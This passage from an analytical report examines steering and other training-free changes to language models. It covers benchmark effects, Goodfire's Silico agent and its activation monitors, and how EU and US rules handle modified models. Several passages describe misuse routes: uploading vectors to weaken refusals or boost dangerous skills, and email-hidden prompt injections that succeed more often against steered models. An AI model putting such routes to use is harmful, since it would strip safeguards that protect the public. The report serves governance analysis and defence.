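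Bobe and colleagues found that steering for spam also changed models' scores on 200 questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B lost 9.5 points, Gemma-3-1B lost 2.5 and OLMo-1B gained 8.5. These three models started at 22% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their changes may be mostly noise. Mistral-7B's loss of 10 points is more worrying, because a model of that size can normally do much better than guessing. Steering for film reviews changed scores by no more than 4 points.

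The result most relevant to misuse is on reasoning, where the method achieved almost nothing. On multiple-choice mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B gained 3.1 points, the other small models stayed flat or got slightly worse, and Mistral-7B lost 2 points. Bobe and colleagues attribute this to the models scoring close to chance, which left steering nothing to amplify. The spam baseline was also close to chance, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or just isn't expressing it.

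A probe, a much simpler tool, also does better at classifying emails, the task that *Deep Noir* handles best. A probe trained on the activations for 50 examples classified 90% to 93% of new emails correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for the steered models with 1 billion weights. A probe only sorts inputs, so it can't improve what the model writes, but neither main test required the model to write anything.

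### Did interpretability beat a search?

*Deep Noir* compares targets chosen with interpretability methods to random ones. Bobe and colleagues kept the same direction and tried 30 random combinations of layer, heads and strength. Their method scored 14 points higher than random search with Llama, 20 with OLMo and 33 with Gemma. They conclude that the logit lens and the choice of heads provide information that random search can't.

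The comparison may have been unfair to random search. The best strengths were about 0.2 for Llama and OLMo and 1.0 for Gemma. If the random strengths were spread evenly from 0.01 to 20, only about one in twenty would have been 1.0 or lower, and most of the rest would have been far too strong. The automated method tried at least eight strengths for each combination of layer and heads, or 24 for a single layer with all three head counts. A fairer test would give random search the same number of attempts and the same tuning of strength.

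Another comparison varied only the layer. Using the middle layer instead of the top-ranked one cut Llama's gain from 21 points to 9, OLMo's from 20 to 14 and Gemma's from 26 to 1. This is better evidence that the ranking helps, although a program that tried every layer might have found the same ones. The models have only 16 to 26 layers, far fewer than the thousands of settings covered by a blind search like Ng's.

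The evidence about heads is harder to interpret. A matrix mixes the heads' outputs before they enter the running sum, so no position in that sum belongs to one head. *Deep Noir* nevertheless treats a block of 256 positions in Gemma's running sum as the selected head's own and restricts the vector to that block. Removing this restriction eliminated the gain, but it also made the change larger, and too large a change does damage by itself. Restricting the vector to 256 random positions would show whether the choice of head matters.

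Another problem is that representation engineering, an older steering method used for comparison, may not have been steering the model at all. On film reviews, it scored exactly the same as the unmodified model in all 15 tests of 100 reviews. A vector with any real effect would probably have changed at least one of those scores.

### Handing the work to an AI agent

Unlike *Deep Noir*, which follows a fixed procedure, an AI agent can choose its own experiments. Goodfire now sells such an agent, called Silico. A subscription costs $1,000 a month and covers roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Customers can exchange their credits for time on graphics chips or connect their own chips. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire presents Silico partly as a way to improve models and claims that the internals that make a model interpretable also "make it more capable".

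Balsam thinks Silico handles most machine-learning research tasks fairly well, but he compares the user to a professor supervising a hundred graduate students and warns that even a brilliant agent can miss a detail that invalidates the whole result. The user has to catch such mistakes. This limits what a novice could do with Silico, because someone who can't tell a real improvement from a lucky result can't supervise the search for one.

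The examples he gives on The Cognitive Revolution are impressive, but they come from the company selling the product. During a one-day internal event, staff built detectors for biological risk in protein models and removed half the parameters from some models with no loss of performance. We can't tell from successes alone how often the agent fails, or whether a customer would do as well as Goodfire's own researchers.

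Researchers could measure an agent's ability to make such changes by giving it an open model, a set of questions and a fixed computing budget, and asking it to raise the model's score without training. They would test the modified model on questions the agent had never seen. Comparing the result with that of a second agent, which has the same budget but can change only the prompt, would show how much access to the model's internals added. In late 2026 an agent can almost certainly write the code, since Claude already helped with the test program for the Qwen3-4B experiment on repeated layers. Choosing a good target and checking the gain honestly are harder.

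Researchers would have to repeat the test with human participants to find out whether a tool makes it easier for people to improve a model. They would randomly assign people with similar programming experience to work with or without the tool, then count how many improved a model's performance on new questions. Download counts are easier to collect, but they include people who tried the example code once as well as people who obtained a better model.

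Goodfire screens what customers do with Silico, using language models as judges along with monitors that read activations. Balsam says the company doesn't mind if someone removes refusals from a model with 8 billion weights, but wouldn't allow it for a highly capable one with trillions. It also wants customers to talk to the company before using Silico for hacking research. Drawing the line by capability makes sense, because a change that does no harm in a small model could be dangerous in one that can already carry out attacks. Controlling access to computing power also has more effect on large models, since few people can run them at home. Goodfire has already applied some of its methods to open models as large as Kimi K3.

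### Closed models, and a provider that offers steering

These tools don't work on a closed model if customers can only exchange text with it, because the activations never leave the company's servers. Finding the right features in an open model doesn't help either. A vector only works in the model it came from or a closely related one, and even with a suitable vector, a customer couldn't add it to the closed model.

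A provider could remove this obstacle by offering steering as a service, as Goodfire did with open models. Customers could then change the internals of the strongest models for the first time, without needing the weights or hardware. They could tune the steering strength on their own questions, as they now tune a prompt.

The added risk would depend on what the provider let customers adjust. If it offered a short list of named features, each with a limited range, it could test the settings in advance. If customers could upload any vector, the provider couldn't screen it by name. Someone could then weaken the model's refusals or, if the research on reasoning vectors carries over, make it better at a dangerous task.

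The provider would still have defences that are lost when people run a model themselves. It could monitor the activations during every request, check the answers, block an account or switch the feature off. It would also have reason to build any general improvement into the model for everyone, so the gains left for customers to discover would mostly be specific to their own tasks.

Steering can also create a weakness for the customer. In *Deep Noir*, steering the three smallest models to classify spam made all of them easier to fool with instructions hidden in an email. The attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time against the steered Gemma, up from 15.3%. For Mistral-7B, however, steering lowered the rate from 97.5% to 61.1%. A provider offering steering would therefore have to test each combination of model and task.

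## Rules for models that are improved after release

When someone changes an open-weight model, it may perform differently from the version its developer tested. Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for the changed model, and developers have to decide before release how much improvement by other people to plan for. In the European Union, responsibility depends on how much computing power the change uses.

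### The one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose (broadly capable) AI models. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act states that people can modify such a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens.

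Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risks are large-scale risks, for example to public health or security, that are specific to the most advanced models.) Few modifiers could easily judge this for themselves, so the guidelines add an indicative criterion based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

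compute for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Modifiers who can't find or estimate the original figure instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of new text takes more compute than training a small one. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly and to use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright.

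A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, with fairly light duties in most cases. It must document the modification, summarise the data used for it and adopt a copyright policy. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the new version for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

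The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to exclude most fine-tuning. According to the FAQ, a modifier becomes a provider only by crossing the threshold, whereas the guidelines treat crossing it as an indication that the change is significant.

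The threshold appears unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are more likely to be mistakes than signs of a new version, because the contents it describes match the 2025 text, and the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, doesn't seem to affect the threshold either. The changes that Mayer Brown lists mostly concern high-risk systems, watermarks and sexual images.

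### The numbers for a repeated-layer model

RYS-XLarge, Ng's version of Qwen2-72B that runs seven layers twice, is older than the guidelines, but it shows how far a training-free change can be from the threshold. For large language models that use all their weights for every token, the European Commission suggests this estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. With 72 billion weights and about 7 trillion tokens, Qwen2-72B took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A third of that is 10²⁴.

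Ng's search ran the model without training it. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. (The other four in the formula come from the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights.) Suppose that testing one setting took 16,000 tokens, or 500 for each of 32 questions. Without counting the repeated layers, the 3,241 settings would take

3,241 × 16,000 × 2 × 72 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

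The average block in the search covered about 27 of the 80 layers, so repeating it adds roughly a third to the compute and brings the total to about 10¹⁹, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. With ten times as many tokens per setting, the search would still have used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

Under the guidelines, training compute for a model without systemic risk includes only operations that contribute directly to updating the weights. Ng updated no weights, so his modification counts as zero training compute, no matter how long he searched.

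The count is broader for models with systemic risk. It generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but excludes evaluations and exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. A search for the best layers to repeat might or might not count. Including it would make no practical difference, because 10¹⁹ operations is less than 1/300,000 of the lowest threshold for a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

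### What the threshold leaves out

The one-third rule uses compute to estimate how much a modification changes a model. This makes some sense for training, since a longer run on more data usually changes a model more. Compute is a poor measure of the change from internal interventions, because amplifying the right attention heads takes no more compute than amplifying the wrong ones.

The rule is also weak for fine-tuning. Training Qwen2-72B on another 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0014% of the original training. Crossing the threshold would take about 2.3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals or teaches it a dangerous subject would almost always use far fewer. The rule therefore misses changes that are probably more dangerous than repeating a block of layers, and an amendment aimed only at internal interventions would fix the less important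 part of the problem.

The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. It doesn't think every modifier needs to be treated as a provider, and its *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. The experiments with internal changes mostly support leaving small modifications out, since a company that gains two points on a mathematics test by rescaling some attention heads hasn't created a new danger that a regulator needs to know about.

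Another argument for a high threshold is that the original provider is still responsible. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. The guidelines justify giving duties to those who make large changes by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee those changes, which suggests that the provider should foresee smaller ones. Hacker and Holweg (2025) also argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that, for general-purpose models, it is cheaper for one developer to deal with a risk at its source than for a thousand companies to deal with it separately.

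However, this works only if the original provider has a duty to look for misuse. Qwen2-72B was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk, these rules don't require its developer or anyone who modifies it to test it for dangerous capabilities. Even for more advanced models, it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

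The final guidelines also seem to have dropped a safeguard from the consultation draft. As Hacker and Holweg describe the draft, a modifier would also have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the modification took the combined training compute past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. If a company added 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the addition would be only 22% of the original training compute. The company would have counted as a provider under the draft but would not under the final criterion.

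Whatever the compute threshold, the provider rules would not cover someone who modifies a model privately for an attack. A person counts as a provider only if they place a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who downloads a model, adds a steering vector and keeps the result private isn't doing that. The rules can cover companies that sell or distribute improved models, and so affect which ones an attacker can find ready-made, but stopping the attacker requires criminal law.

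The rules fit steering better when a company hosts the model. The European Commission notes that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a customer has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through a company's servers as an example. By the same reasoning, a company that let customers turn features up and down in its own closed model would probably be responsible for the result. That seems right, because the company could test the available settings and monitor their use.

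### A test of consequences

Hacker and Holweg want regulators to keep the compute threshold but add consequence scanning, a structured check for new risks that a modification might introduce. A modifier could count as a provider under either test. They argue that compute alone is a poor guide because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and some modifications involve no training.

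Their examples of modifications without training are mostly changes to the model's input. A system that lets a model search an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, but one that lets it search the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not. A system prompt (a company's standing instructions to the model) would usually be a minor change, unless the instructions were to produce something like hate speech.

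The list of common techniques doesn't include internal interventions, but system prompts are a reasonable comparison because they also leave the weights unchanged and can alter every answer. Under the proposed test, repeating seven layers to gain about a point on general benchmarks would probably count as a minor change. Someone who distributed a steering vector that made a model more willing to help with weapons could count as a provider, even if the vector took a few seconds to compute.

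A scan may not show what an internal change will do. Someone can read a system prompt to see what the model is being told to do, but can't work out a vector's effects by reading its 4,000 numbers. The vector's name isn't enough either, since Raj found that vectors meant to change behaviour also lowered mathematics scores. Whoever modifies a model would therefore have to test it for dangerous capabilities, which many small companies aren't equipped to do. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that testing every modification would be a heavy burden. Requiring tests only when a company distributes a modified version of a very capable model would keep the number of tests manageable.

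EU law already has rules for people who modify high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider. Someone who substantially modifies an existing high-risk system can also become its provider. The definition of a substantial modification has no compute threshold. It depends on whether the original assessment covered the change and whether the change affects compliance or the system's purpose. Amplifying attention heads in a recruitment system could therefore have legal consequences, even though the same change to a general-purpose model wouldn't. But because this rule depends on what the system is for, it isn't designed to cover a general-purpose model that becomes better at hacking.

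### Measuring improvements in training compute

Developers can also allow for later improvements when they test a model before release. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training. They reviewed five kinds:

- giving the model tools, for example by fine-tuning it to use a web browser
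- better prompting
- scaffolding, or software that organises a model's work into steps
- generating several answers and selecting one
- generating data for further training

Internal interventions aren't one of the five, but the same measure applies to them.

Different enhancements improve different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the improvements into compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If *S*(*C*) is the score of a model trained with compute *C*, and an enhancement raises that score to *s*, then

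compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*, where *S*(*C*′) = *s*

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys enhancements made after training. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. This is stronger evidence against the EU threshold than the experiments with internal changes, because an enhancement can match a fivefold increase in training compute while using far less than the threshold of one third of the original compute.

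The repeated layers in Qwen3-8B allow a rough comparison. Suppose that Qwen3-14B, the next larger model in the family, saw the same training text, so that it took 1.75 times as much compute. On MATH-500 it scored 4.2 points more than the unmodified smaller model, while repeating layers gained 0.6 points. If scores rise evenly with each multiplication of compute, the gain from repetition is

1.75^(0.6 / 4.2) ≈ 1.08

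or the equivalent of 8% more training compute. On GSM8K, the larger model scored only 0.8 points more and repetition gained 2.0, so the same calculation gives 1.75^(2.0 / 0.8), or about 4.

The measure becomes unreliable when models are close to the maximum score, as the second figure shows. Much of a 0.8-point difference could be due to chance, and a small change in that difference would change the result considerably. The MATH-500 figure is also uncertain, since the 0.6-point gain could be due to chance. But it comes from a harder test with more room for improvement, and it suggests a gain far below the fivefold increase that most of the surveyed enhancements provide.

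### Safety margins and elicitation

If a model can improve this much after testing, a developer needs a safety margin. This means treating the model as more capable than its test results show and strengthening safeguards before it reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose a developer expects models to become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations of training, and expects later enhancements to have the same effect as five times as much training. It should have stronger safeguards ready at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If repeating layers inside the model added another 8%, that threshold would fall to about 1.85 × 10²⁵. A margin wide enough for tools and scaffolding would usually also cover internal changes of the size reported so far.

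However, a single factor can hide the most important changes, because an enhancement might improve a model's abilities very little on average but improve its hacking a great deal. The margin should therefore be set separately for each dangerous ability, using tests of that ability. It should also be wider for an open-weight model, because the developer has to allow at release for every enhancement that people will discover while copies remain in use. The developer of a closed model can test it again when someone discovers a new enhancement, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if necessary.

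Better elicitation reduces the margin a developer needs, because the tests then show more of what the model can do. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised methods and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's summary of this duty doesn't mention changes to activations or layers.

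Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, signatories should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Examples include fine-tuning, prompting, tools and scaffolding. Signatories should also leave a safety margin in case the model is later improved or tests have underestimated its abilities. The examples don't include training-free changes inside the model, but the general standard would cover them if attackers could realistically use them. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with legally binding duties.

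Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks that explain how they assess dangerous capabilities. These began as voluntary commitments, and companies can revise them. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will soon require large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them and uses outside testers. The Act lets companies choose how to elicit capabilities in these tests, so it does not require fine-tuning or internal interventions.

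A developer can't test every possible steering vector, but it could include a short search in its evaluations. It would start with the best prompt, tools and fine-tuning for a dangerous task, then test whether rescaling attention heads or repeating layers improves performance further. If the improvement were consistently negligible, the developer would have good evidence for leaving these methods out of later tests. A large improvement would justify a wider safety margin.

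### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Both laws apply to frontier models, defined as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that both count the compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications toward this threshold.

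The New York text refers to "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could be broader than the EU's count, because it doesn't say that a modification has to update the weights. But the limit is a fixed amount of compute, and Qwen2-72B's training used only about 3% of it. Adding Ng's search would not visibly change that share. A model that already exceeds the limit keeps its classification with or without the modification.

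Third parties who make small changes are also unlikely to become frontier developers. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to meet the limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on other companies' models don't qualify. So a company that offered a steered version of someone else's open model would probably have no duties under the Act.

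According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version of New York's Act also covered models derived from a frontier model by distillation, but the amended Act removed this provision. A company could therefore transfer some of a frontier model's ability to a much cheaper model without bringing the cheaper model under the law.

New York's law includes one duty that doesn't depend on the amount of compute. Before deploying a substantially modified version of a frontier model, the developer must publish a new transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. This duty could apply when a developer improves its own frontier model with internal interventions, even though no weights change. Each developer's own framework must explain when a modification is substantial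 enough to require a new report, so the rule's effect depends heavily on those explanations.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information from a model that people can find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles a test of marginal risk, but it compares the model with sources such as books and websites, not with an unmodified version of the same model.

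Large frontier developers that break the New York rules, for example by not reporting an incident or not following their own framework, face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalties wouldn't apply to an individual who modifies a downloaded model.

### Withholding or staging the release of weights

These laws hardly reach people who modify a model later, so another way to reduce the risk is to delay or withhold the weights. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use, or gives the weights to selected researchers. It publishes the weights later if nobody has found a serious problem. OpenAI did a version of this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes from smallest to largest between February and November. The second was GPT-2 Medium, which Akhtar and colleagues later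 used to test neuron amplification.

A staged release would give outside researchers time to look for post-training enhancements while the developer can still change its plans. The researchers would need access to the model's activations as well as its text to test interventions inside the model. The delay would also help defenders prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model can find.

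Advocates of open models object that a delay also holds back useful work. Almost every experiment with internal changes described so far, including those that revealed the methods' weaknesses, depended on open weights. The AI Act partly accepts this argument. It exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from some of the usual documentation, and the European Commission explains that such models can contribute to research and innovation. The Act still requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

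Another objection is that withholding a model achieves little if a similar one is already available. This follows from Kapoor and colleagues' argument that analysts should compare an open model with existing alternatives. The objection is a good reason not to delay an ordinary model, but it is weaker for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability, because there is no comparable model to download. One company's delay would also help only until a competitor released an equivalent model, so staged release would work best if several developers agreed to it.

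If a developer chooses which researchers get early access, it can favour those who are unlikely to criticise it, and researchers at smaller institutions may have to wait. Clear eligibility rules and an independent body to apply them would help. The European Commission allows developers of open-source models to verify users' identities, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, and to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety. But a model wouldn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions during a first stage in which people can use it only on the developer's paid service.

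The main reasons to stage a model's release are fine-tuning, tools and the model's existing abilities. If a developer would otherwise be comfortable releasing a model, it has little reason to delay just because someone might raise the model's scores by a point or two by repeating layers. If such a small gain would make the model unsafe to release, the developer's safety margin was already too narrow.

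These measures have very different legal force:

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Effect on a small training-free change by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on providers | Law, with fines since August 2026 | Duties stay mainly with the original provider |
| EU one-third threshold | Non-binding interpretation of the Act | Doesn't make the modifier a provider |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | None directly, but signatories should test for realistic misuse |
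| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | Very unlikely to apply |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | Very unlikely to apply |
| Compute and consequence test | Proposed | Could make a distributor a provider if the change adds a major risk |
| Staged release of weights | Voluntary for developers, proposed as a wider practice | Delays the change until people have the weights |
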